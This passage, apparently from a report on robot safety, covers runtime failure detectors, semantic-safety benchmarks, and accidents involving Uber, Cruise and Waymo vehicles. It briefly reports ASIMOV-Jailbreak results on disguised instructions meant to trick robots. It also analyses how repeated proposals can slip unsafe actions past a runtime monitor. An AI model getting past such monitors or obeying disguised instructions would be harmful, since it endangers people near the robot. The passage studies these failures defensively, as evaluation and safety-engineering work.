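*Out-of-distribution detection* compares what a robot senses now with what it sensed in training or in earlier successful runs, and raises an alarm if the difference is large. Its weakness is that many unfamiliar situations are harmless, such as a room with curtains of a new colour, and a robot that stopped for all of them would be useless.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a system that combines this kind of detection with a measure of the robot's indecision. FIPER monitors robots that have learned a task by imitating demonstrations.

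To detect unfamiliar images, FIPER uses two neural networks. Engineers fill one, $g$, with random numbers and never change it. They train the other, $f$, to give the same outputs as $g$ on images from successful runs. The unfamiliarity of an image $O$ is the distance between the two outputs,

$$s(O) = \lVert f(O) - g(O) \rVert.$$

Because $f$ has learned to copy $g$ only on familiar images, the outputs drift apart on anything very different.

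To measure indecision, FIPER has the controller propose many possible movements for the same moment and computes their entropy. Measuring only the distance between the movements would be misleading, because if half pass a trolley on the left and half on the right, they are far apart even though either route would work. In the simplest case, two equally common choices have an entropy of 1 bit, while proposals scattered evenly over eight directions have 3 bits, which suggests that the robot has no clear course of action.

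FIPER normally raises an alarm only if both measures stay high over a short period. Römer and colleagues tested it on five tasks: sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped object into place, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. They changed block sizes, starting positions and other conditions to provoke failures.

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average time of the warning |
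|---|---|---|---|
| Both measures, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% of the way through |
| Both measures, stricter threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either measure, constant threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The warning time is a share of the task's time limit, averaged over the failures that FIPER caught. If the limit were 40 seconds, the sensitive rule would warn after about 12 seconds. This figure doesn't measure how long the robot has left before something falls or breaks, which a person standing next to the robot would want to know.

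Conformal prediction again provides a guarantee, but it limits only false alarms, not missed failures. A guarantee about missed failures would require recordings of failures, which Römer and colleagues chose not to use because producing failures can be dangerous. The false-alarm limit also doesn't apply to the sensitive threshold, which caught the 91 per cent. It applies to the stricter threshold, for which the researchers set limits between 1 and 10 per cent, but they measured a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent. This is probably because many test runs took place under altered conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The researchers also used the same successful runs to train and calibrate the detector, though the proof requires separate ones.

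False alarms matter more than the table suggests, because most runs succeed. Suppose the hospital robot makes 1,000 deliveries and 50 would fail. The sensitive rule catches about 46 of the failures but also interrupts about 333 of the 950 good deliveries, so only 12 per cent of its alarms are real. With the stricter rule, 19 per cent are real, but it misses 14 failures. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the robot does after each one. Slowing down for ten seconds loses little time, but if the robot calls a nurse at every alarm, the sensitive rule would interrupt staff about 379 times.

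### Robots driven by vision-language-action models

The robots in FIPER's tests had each learned a single task, whereas a *vision-language-action model* is meant to do many. Engineers make one by taking a model trained on images and text and training it further on recordings of robots at work. The resulting model uses camera images, a written instruction and the position of the robot's joints to produce the next short series of movements. *SAFE* (2025) reports that such models succeed at 80 to 90 per cent of tasks they have trained on, but at only 30 to 60 per cent of new ones.

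Unfamiliarity is an especially poor warning sign for robots meant to handle unfamiliar instructions. The SAFE detector instead monitors the numbers inside the model that controls the robot as it works. The researchers found that these internal states moved into the same region when different tasks went wrong, for example when the robot dropped a pot. They trained a small network on successful and failed runs to recognise that region, then tested it on tasks that were not in the training data.

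The researchers measured how well SAFE and other detectors worked by the probability, in per cent, that a failed run gets a higher alarm score than a successful one. Random guessing would score 50. Across the simulated tests, the best version of SAFE scored 78 on new tasks, and the best existing method scored about 74. SAFE is useful, but it still ranked more than one in five pairs of failed and successful runs the wrong way round, which makes it a weak basis for letting a robot work near patients. It runs in less than a thousandth of a second, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

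SAFE was also tested on a real arm with 13 tasks, including three held back as new, and performed about as well as the alternatives or better. To judge how early the warnings came, people marked when each failed simulated run went wrong. SAFE could reach high accuracy early in a run, potentially before that moment. Like FIPER's, its guarantee limits only false alarms, and strictly it doesn't extend to new tasks, because the threshold is based on familiar ones.

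More recent detectors focus on timing and real robots. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of two measures crosses its threshold. Its six real-world tasks include long kitchen and drawer tasks, with about 80 runs per controller. *FailureSpot* (2026) tries to identify when a run starts to fail and compares its estimate with the true moment. This is a better test for safety than checking whether the detector raised an alarm at any point, because that simpler measure counts an alarm as correct even if the robot has already spilled something.

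All these detectors predict whether the robot will fail at its task, not whether it will hurt someone. A perfect failure detector would flag a robot that drops an apple, which is harmless, but not one that successfully hands a toddler a cup of scalding tea.

### Hazards that depend on meaning

Roboticists call the ability to avoid such mistakes *semantic safety*. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report on Google DeepMind's robot models, describes it as respecting the countless common-sense constraints of places where people live and work. A distance sensor can measure how far the pan handle sticks out past the stove's edge. To recognise the danger, the robot must know that the pan is hot, that children grab things and that a child is in the room.

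Speed limits and protective distances don't protect against semantic hazards, so these hazards strengthen the case that some robots need awareness in practice. Designing a robot for a narrow task is still an alternative. A delivery robot that carries soup in a locked compartment, which only a nurse can open, doesn't need to know what a toddler might do with the soup. This doesn't work for a household robot that cooks, cleans and tidies, because no designer can lock away everything in a home that could hurt somebody.

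A test of semantic safety is informative only if the robot has to look at its surroundings to recognise the danger. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) distinguishes instructions that are dangerous in themselves, such as "stab the doll", from instructions that are dangerous only in a particular scene. In its example, a robot is told to turn on a switch that powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. This could start a fire, but the robot can't tell that from the instruction alone. According to the paper, existing tests for robots consist almost entirely of instructions that are dangerous in themselves, which a chatbot could reject without a camera.

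A robot can also score well on dangerous scenes by refusing everything. *GuardianBench* (2026) prevents this by pairing the same picture with both a safe and an unsafe instruction. A model that has only learned to associate stoves with danger will wrongly refuse to wipe the table next to one.

### The ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind introduced the first ASIMOV benchmark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), where it also tried to make robots safer by giving them written rules. The company's first *Gemini Robotics* (2025) report scored models by how often their safety judgements matched people's.

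In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) expanded the benchmark into ASIMOV-2.0. They used programs to turn reports of injuries treated in about 100 American hospitals into 319 written scenes and 287 short artificial videos, and people supplied the correct answers. In another 164 cases, a model received a picture and a rule about the robot's body, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and had to point to objects the robot could handle.

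| What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scene | 92% right, on average, for three leading models |
| Judge how a proposed action would change the risk | 74% for the top model |
| Judge how severe the injury would be after that action | 66% for the top model |
| Find the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury, to within half a second | 56% of videos, for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
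| Avoid pointing to any object that breaks the robot's limits | 61% of pictures at best |

The tasks differ in difficulty, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the models were much better at naming a danger than at working out what to do about it. They were also less accurate when they saw the danger on video than when they read about it. The gap was 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 per cent for GPT-5.

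These were the leading models in September 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The weaknesses may also be easy to reduce. After extra training that included only 200 examples with explicit reasoning steps, one of Google's robot models broke the rules about its body less often than any of the major models.

In July 2026 Google DeepMind added a test called ASIMOV-Agentic. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) explains that it measures whether the model that plans a robot's work refuses unsafe steps, recognises impossible tasks and, as in KnowNo, asks a person when uncertain. Parada, who heads robotics at the company, calls Gemini Robotics ER 2 its safest robotics model to date at following constraints and detecting people nearby, but the announcement gives no scores.

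*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes the current version of Gemini Robotics, which dates from November 2026, as Google's most capable vision-language-action model. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the model checks its reasoning for hazards while the robot moves, and safe completion of tasks rose by 33 per cent with obstacles nearby and by 43 per cent with people nearby. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 43 per cent rise could be from 65 to 93 per cent or from 30 to 43 per cent, and a hospital could not accept either result.

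Google also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests whether disguised instructions can trick robots into dangerous actions. Infobae reports that the system resisted 99.5 per cent of these instructions when the language model Gemini 4 Argon supervised it, compared with 82 per cent for Gemini Robotics ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* gives 98.8 and 73.5 per cent. The two reports may refer to different measures, but both show a large improvement. All the figures come from Google, which built the robots' software, and Infobae notes that nobody outside the company has verified them.

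### Knowing that something is dangerous and still doing it

Independent tests suggest that recognising danger doesn't reliably lead to safe behaviour. *CAPSafe* (2026) tested models on judging single household actions and on planning whole household tasks. Strong models could accurately identify unsafe actions when given a detailed description of the surroundings, but the same kind of models had trouble producing long plans that were both safe and successful, particularly around severe hazards.

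One likely reason is that steps that are safe on their own can be dangerous in combination. In 67 per cent of the unsafe tasks, the danger was present only during the task, as when a robot turns on the stove and then goes to fetch something. In 19 per cent it was present only afterwards, and in 14 per cent it was present both during and after. Showing the models examples of safe plans consistently helped. General safety guidelines helped only the commercial models, so a robot that can state a safety rule may still not apply it.

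Unlike CAPSafe, tests by Robocurve, a company that evaluates robots under real conditions, include cameras and motors. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* describes a trial in which a baby doll lay next to a baguette and testers told the robot to stab the object that wasn't the bread. Across the tests, robots crossed the accepted risk limit 27 per cent of the time, and 88 per cent of the time when the testers blurred the camera images.

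According to Mehr News' *روبات جدید گوگل آسیب نرساندن به کودکان را میآموزد*, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to stab the doll but placed a can on a lit stove and a tool in a toaster. Both outlets repeat reports from British newspapers, so the method is uncertain. If the figures are right, they connect noticing unfamiliar situations with recognising danger. A robot can't recognise the danger to a baby if it can't recognise the baby, but one that noticed how blurred its images were could have stopped and asked.

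Stopping to ask is one of several reasonable responses, but older tests often counted only "do it" and "refuse". *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) allows six: carrying out the instruction, refusing, asking for clarification, carrying it out within limits, fixing the problem first, or calling a person. For example, a robot that finds a pan handle sticking out should turn it inwards and then continue. The benchmark has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that unfold over time, which test whether a model changes its response as a scene develops.

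A robot must also act in time. In the ASIMOV videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged the last useful moment to intervene by up to 0.75 seconds on average. At full speed, the hospital robot travels 1.1 metres in that time, well over its normal stopping distance. The model was answering a question about a recorded accident, whereas a robot in a corridor has to decide before it knows whether an accident will happen.

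UA.News reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on remote servers, which adds to the delay because each command takes time to travel. A smaller model on board the robot would avoid this extra delay, but Jindal and colleagues found that smaller models generally recognised dangers less well. GPT-5-mini, for instance, was 20 per cent less accurate than GPT-5 at naming the most likely injury.

Engineers can reduce this conflict by dividing the work between slow and fast systems. A pan handle usually sticks out for minutes, so a slow model has time to detect it. A child who runs out from behind a trolley leaves less than a second to react, but a simple distance sensor can trigger the brakes without identifying the child. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes this kind of layering, with one model that reasons about meaning and separate systems that prevent collisions. Hazards remain difficult when they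 arise suddenly and the robot has to understand the situation to recognise them, as when a patient reaches for a cup just as the robot pours boiling water into it.

### Rare hazards and months of use

A benchmark tests only the hazards that its designers included. If the 319 written scenes in ASIMOV-2.0 were a random sample of injuries, a circumstance that accounts for one injury in 10,000 would have only a 3 per cent chance of appearing. Jindal and colleagues made rare types of injury more likely to appear by balancing the sample across medical diagnoses. But the hospital reports describe past injuries, mostly with no robot present, so they include few accidents that only a robot would cause, such as one caused by a tray left at a height where no person would put it.

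The researchers also removed scenes their human judges disagreed on, and videos where the judges' estimates of the last useful moment varied too much. This makes the answers more trustworthy but removes ambiguous situations, where a robot is most likely to need help.

A high score for one site may not carry over to another. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for supervising robots at work, treats ASIMOV-Agentic as necessary but not sufficient, because it checks a model under test conditions and doesn't settle what a particular robot may do in a particular place. Google's demonstrations illustrate how far conditions can differ, since engineers had specifically trained the model for every task in its launch video, according to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*.

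A short test can miss weaknesses that appear when a robot repeats a task many times. In a pilot at Mercedes-Benz factories, robots running Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts with a 96 per cent success rate. At that rate, a robot that handled 500 parts a day would make 20 mistakes. Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, told reporters that eliminating the remaining failures would be hard. Most of those mistakes would be harmless in a parts tray, but 20 mistakes a day in a hospital would eventually include a harmful one.

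The robot and its surroundings also change over months. Its camera lens gets dirty, the hospital buys new beds, and a software update alters how the model responds to an instruction. A benchmark run with a clean lens in week 1 can't show how the robot will behave in week 30, and the Robocurve result for blurred images suggests that the difference could be large.

The way people respond to alarms can also change. If the hospital robot used FIPER's sensitive alarm and made 200 successful deliveries a day, it would raise about 70 false alarms a day. After a few weeks, a busy nurse might start pressing "continue" without looking, but KnowNo's guarantee depends on her answering correctly.

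## What accidents and safety records of deployed robots show

People who supervise a machine tend to stop watching it once it usually works. This is called *automation complacency*, and a nurse who presses "continue" without looking is an example. It contributed to a death in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The supervisor in the driver's seat had been looking down towards her phone.

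Deployed robots encounter events that no benchmark designer thought of, and after a serious accident, investigators work out what the robot detected and when. Their reports are good evidence of which ability the robot lacked, but weaker evidence that the ability would have prevented the harm, because nobody can repeat the accident with the ability added. The reports also leave out the trips on which the same weakness hurt nobody.

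### Uber's test car in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents without assigning blame. Its report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour (71 kilometres an hour).

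| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
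| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from the usual goal of that kind of object, such as a vehicle following its lane. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the previous positions. An unknown object had no usual goal, so the software treated it as stationary. The woman was walking steadily across the road, and the car measured her position repeatedly, but it kept discarding the earlier positions that would have shown her direction.

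On Endsley's scale, perception worked, because the car detected her about 110 metres before the point of impact. Comprehension failed, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and projection failed too. The software could have projected her path well without knowing what she was, because anything that has moved steadily to the right for three seconds will probably keep moving right. In the terms of Meertens and colleagues, the car mainly lacked temporal awareness. It also lacked some metacognitive awareness, because it didn't slow down when its repeated changes of classification indicated that its perception was unreliable.

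A correct prediction would have been useful even quite late. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was doing 19.9 metres per second and had about 48 metres left. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and allowed it to build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching full braking would therefore have taken 1.4 seconds and 25.6 metres, and the car would still have been moving at 15.0 metres per second. The total stopping distance was

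$$25.6 + \frac{15.0^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 42 \text{ metres},$$

so the car could have stopped about six metres short of her, even within Uber's limits.

A simpler braking rule would also have helped. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to avoid violent braking at false alarms, giving the software time to check the hazard and the supervisor time to take over, although the car did not alert her during that second. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and was set to slow down gradually.

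Suppose the car had instead braked fully as soon as it recognised the emergency. It had about 22 metres left, and the Tempe police estimated that it could decelerate at an average of 9.0 metres per second squared on that road. If the brakes took 0.2 seconds to act, it would have hit her at about 23 kilometres an hour instead of 63. She might have survived even if the car had been no better at identifying or locating her before the last moment.

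The car also came with Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched both off while its software was driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection. After the accident, Uber made Volvo's systems available again, allowed full braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable collision, and changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's classification changed. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, but this was the company's own claim about an accident it already knew about.

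The NTSB gave the supervisor's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. An attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow the car before hitting her. In effect, the car's safety depended on the supervisor's situation awareness, and Uber did too little to maintain it.

### Cruise's driverless taxi in San Francisco

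On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The car was in the adjacent lane, one car length ahead of the taxi (Carrier Management, 2024). The taxi ran over her and stopped, then pulled over towards the side of the road with her trapped beneath it, dragging her 20 feet, or about six metres (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

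Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Until the first collision, the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors the taxi made afterwards: it failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the taxi had hit her, and was wrong about its own location. It classified the event as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

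The first error was in perception, and the misclassification was an error in comprehension. The taxi also lacked bodily self-awareness, since it failed to identify where something had struck it. A person who feels a bump under the front wheels knows not to drive on, even without seeing what caused it.

Spatial awareness might have been enough to prevent the second movement. The taxi had been tracking a pedestrian, who then disappeared from view right next to it. Since a person can't simply cease to exist, her disappearance was a reason to stay still. To recognize this, the taxi would have needed to keep a record of her and compare it with what its sensors now detected.

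A fixed rule to stay put after any collision until a person has checked could have done the same job. Pulling over was supposed to bring the taxi to a safe state, but it was in a safer one before it moved. The car could follow this rule without identifying what it hit, or where. The rule would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane after a scraped bumper, which could cause another crash on a fast road. On city streets, where traffic moves more slowly, these drawbacks seem acceptable.

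The evidence on Cruise is less independent than the NTSB's on Uber. Koopman (2024) analysed the accident using a report that Cruise commissioned, and describes that report as two documents: 109 pages by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, largely about who knew and said what, and a redacted 86-page technical analysis. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients include Cruise and GM, and that the report omits GM's internal discussions. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. According to Cruise's published account, one of the department's reasons was that Cruise failed to disclose the dragging when the two met the morning after the accident.

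### School buses, hidden police officers and flooded roads

More recent cases come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. When Waymo finds a safety defect, it files a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The cars usually stay on the road and get new software.

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too soon. Austin's school district documented 19 illegal passes, one while a student was still in the road (NPR, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025).

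The cause that Waymo gave in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) suggests that more prediction does not always make a robot safer. Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Afterwards, a car that had detected a school bus and was correctly waiting for it would sometimes treat its waiting as an obstruction and move off to clear the way. The error concerned the effect of the car's own waiting, which is part of agentive awareness. A purely reactive rule, "stay still while the stop arm is out", would have been safer than the prediction. The remedy came close to this rule by putting waiting for the bus ahead of not impeding other vehicles.

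Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025, and it reported no collisions. But according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the violations happened after the update, so the prediction method can't have been the only problem. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

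The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later incidents. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a question to a remote assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Stopping to ask was the right response to uncertainty, but the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Drivers at the scene did no better, as five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

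TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* summarises Waymo's filing for another recall, which concerns memory. According to the filing, a police officer directing traffic at a junction on 8 May 2026 signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The car didn't retain the signal, and once the junction looked clear it drove in and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstacle. A crash report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) probably describes the same collision, in Austin, and gives the car's speed as 8 miles an hour, with damage to both cars but no reported injuries.

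The officer hidden by traffic poses the same problem as the child hidden by the trolley. A driver who can no longer see the officer knows that the order to stop still applies. The car needed only a little memory to store the order until an officer cancelled it. No rule based only on current sensor readings would have been enough, unless it kept the car out of every junction where police might direct traffic.

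In other cases Waymo did restrict where its cars could go. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. The car had the relevant information but took the wrong action. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars off fast roads when and where flooding was likely, which required someone to predict flooding from weather information and maps before a car reached it.

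Waymo's motorway driving shows how hard it can be to lift a restriction on where a robot operates. In April and May 2026, 13 Waymo cars drove into motorway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, some past ramp-closure signs and others between the cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the Bay Area cases to cars that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo suspended motorway driving, updated the software and resumed in late June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. California then banned the cars from its motorways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo withdrew from motorways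 nationwide.

In most of these Uber, Cruise and Waymo cases, the car's sensors detected the woman with the bicycle, the bus, the officer or the water in good time. The cars then failed to keep that information or use it. A handful of cases that attracted investigators is not a fair sample of all failures, but they suggest that better sensors alone would not have been enough.

### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

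Investigated failures reveal little about how often a fleet causes harm. Measuring that requires the number of crashes and the distance driven. Waymo's cars had covered more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding 2 million a week, according to NHTSA figures reported by NPR. In the cities where it operates, Waymo claims 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and 92 per cent fewer with injured pedestrians. Rivers reports that by late 2026 the company was claiming 95 per cent fewer serious crashes.

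The percentages come from Waymo, which sells the rides, but NPR notes that separate analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo compares its cars with "statistically comparable human benchmarks", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The result depends heavily on which human driving counts as comparable, because people also drive on roads and in weather that Waymo avoids.

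A made-up example gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose human drivers have one serious crash per million miles in ordinary conditions and six in bad ones, and do a tenth of their driving in bad ones. Their average is then

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 6 = 1.5$$

crashes per million miles. A driverless fleet that was no better than people, but stayed at home in bad conditions, would have one crash per million miles. It could advertise a reduction of 33 per cent. For the same trick to produce 91 per cent, about 92 per cent of all serious human crashes would have to happen in that one tenth of the driving. Avoiding difficult conditions could therefore explain part of Waymo's advantage, but hardly all of it.

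Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would have a 37 per cent chance of completing its first 100 million miles without one. Its chance of completing 300 million miles without one would be 5 per cent. Waymo's figures for serious injuries are more reliable than any claim about deaths could be over that distance, because they are based on more events.

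Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a collision. None of the incidents behind the school bus recall led to one, but a child who ran back for a dropped bag could have been killed. Cars with a low crash rate can still hit people. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, and both NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

Even so, if Waymo's figures are roughly right, they are the strongest evidence so far that a machine can move among people in a changing environment with a low rate of serious harm. Neither Waymo nor the regulators say the cars have experiences, and nothing in the record suggests that the cars would need them. But this safety depends on maps, weather restrictions and remote assistants as well as the cars. Some of the awareness involved is therefore human, and it can fail as it did in Tempe.

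The fleet's record is less helpful on whether a robot needs to predict. Waymo's cars forecast what other road users will do, so their record doesn't show that reactive control is safe. It also doesn't prove that prediction is necessary, because no comparable fleet drives the same streets without it. The school bus recall allows a small comparison of the same cars before and after a change to their prediction software, and in that case the change made them behave worse.

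## Showing that a robot with an internal model is safe

A change to Waymo's prediction software made its cars pull away from school buses they had correctly waited for. Winfield designed his consequence engine to avoid this kind of surprise. The engine only removes actions that are dangerous in its simulation and never proposes any, so Winfield concludes that a robot with the engine "cannot be less safe" than the same robot without it. If he is right, engineers who have already approved a robot's controller can add an internal model without weakening that approval.

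He tests the claim against two kinds of error. The engine may flag a safe action as dangerous, which makes the robot more cautious than it needs to be. It may also fail to flag an unsafe action, in which case the robot would have taken the same action without the engine.

The second answer ignores the possibility that the engine makes both errors in one decision. Suppose the hospital robot's first choice, waiting behind a parked trolley, is safe. The engine wrongly predicts that a bed will hit the robot there and removes that option. The robot's second choice is to pull out round the trolley, into the path of a child. The engine fails to account for the child and allows the action, whereas without the engine the robot would have waited safely.

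Some made-up figures show how much this matters. Suppose the engine flags 5 per cent of safe actions and passes 10 per cent of unsafe ones, and that these errors are independent. The robot's second choice is unsafe 20 per cent of the time, and if the engine flags both choices, the robot stops safely. If the first choice is unsafe with probability $u$, the risk per decision is

$$0.10u + \big[0.90u + 0.05(1-u)\big]\times 0.20 \times 0.10 \;=\; 0.001 + 0.117u.$$

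The first term covers unsafe first choices that the engine fails to remove. The bracket is the chance that the engine removes the first choice, rightly or wrongly. The second choice may then be unsafe, and the engine may miss it.

| First choice unsafe | Risk without the engine | Risk if the robot may try its second choice | Risk if the robot stops at the first flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the time | 2% | 0.33% | 0.20% |
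| 0.1% of the time | 0.100% | 0.112% | 0.010% |

The engine makes the poor controller six times safer and the good one slightly more dangerous. With these figures, it helps only if the controller's first choice is unsafe more than about 0.113 per cent of the time. How much an internal model adds therefore depends on how safe the robot was without it. In the e-puck experiment, the robot without the engine spent a quarter of its time in danger, so the engine had a lot to improve.

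Winfield's claim holds if stopping is safe and the robot stops as soon as the engine flags its first choice. But the good controller would then stop on about 5 per cent of its decisions, nearly always unnecessarily. At the e-puck's rate of two decisions a second, it would stop about once every ten seconds.

Giving the robot more alternatives makes the problem worse. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a monitor that wrongly passes each unsafe action 5 per cent of the time. A planner keeps proposing actions until one passes, and all of them are unsafe. If the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that one gets through in ten tries is

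$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40,$$

and in 50 tries it is 92 per cent. Modern planners often work this way, by trying again after a rejection.

Wan and colleagues prove that engineers should instead limit the chance that the list of approved actions contains any unsafe one. The chance of an unsafe choice then can't exceed that limit, however the planner chooses from the list, even if it is malicious. Winfield's evaluator already produces such a list, so engineers could apply the result to it if they fixed the possible actions beforehand. With ten actions, an error rate of 0.5 per cent for each would keep the list's error rate at or below 5 per cent, whether or not the errors are independent.

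### A simple fallback behind a complicated controller

*Runtime assurance* is a way to use a controller that nobody has been able to verify. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, combines a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a runtime monitor that switches between them. Engineers must design the switching rule for each use. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was first proposed for trying out new controllers on safety-critical machines. *GURU* (2026) reports that the same pattern has spread to flight control and spacecraft.

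In the hospital robot, the high-performance controller could be a learned navigation program, and the fallback could be a routine that brakes in a straight line. The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the robot still has room to stop. At 1.5 metres per second on a dry floor, the robot needs 75 centimetres. If a wet floor cuts its braking force to a third, it needs 2.25 metres. A single rule for all floors has to use the larger distance, so the robot will brake for people it could easily have avoided.

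*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for mobile robots. While the robot operates, the system works out the conditions from which a fallback can still recover, and it can choose among several fallbacks. In tests, it kept the robot safe despite deliberately introduced faults, and it also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. Such a system would let the hospital robot use the shorter distance on dry floors. That gives awareness a useful role within a conventional safety design, but a robot that mistook a wet floor for a dry one would brake too late.

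Winfield's engine resembles the monitor in a Simplex design, but his design has no separate, verified fallback. The original controller picks another action from the list, so if the engine wrongly removes its first choice, the robot may do something worse. Adding a verified stop would fix this in a corridor, but not for a robot that has no safe state.

The fallback can also prevent the robot from completing its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most work on runtime assurance focuses on immediate dangers such as collisions, not on whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. For example, a robot carrying oxygen to a ward could brake correctly at every obstacle but arrive too late.

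### When the controller and the monitor make the same mistake

The figures in the table are correct only if the engine's errors are independent of the controller's. In Winfield's design the errors would often be linked, because both depend on the same object tracker and the simulator runs a copy of the same controller. If the tracker misses a child, the controller keeps the robot moving and the engine rates that action as safe.

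Suppose that half of the poor controller's unsafe choices come from such tracking failures, which the engine never catches. Its risk then falls from 2 per cent to about 1.2 per cent, instead of 0.33 per cent. A second copy of the engine would not help, since it would make the same errors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that ordinary redundancy is vulnerable to such shared faults, which are common in learned components, so engineers combine different algorithms or kinds of sensor. For example, a bumper switch detects obstacles more crudely than a camera, but it still works when the camera's lens is fogged.

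### What engineers can prove

Winfield writes that a safety system is "worthless unless it can be formally shown to be safe". He distinguishes *verification*, which checks that the design is correct, from *validation*, which determines whether the robot is safe in use. He thinks engineers may be able to verify parts of his design, but doubts that they can fully validate the whole robot.

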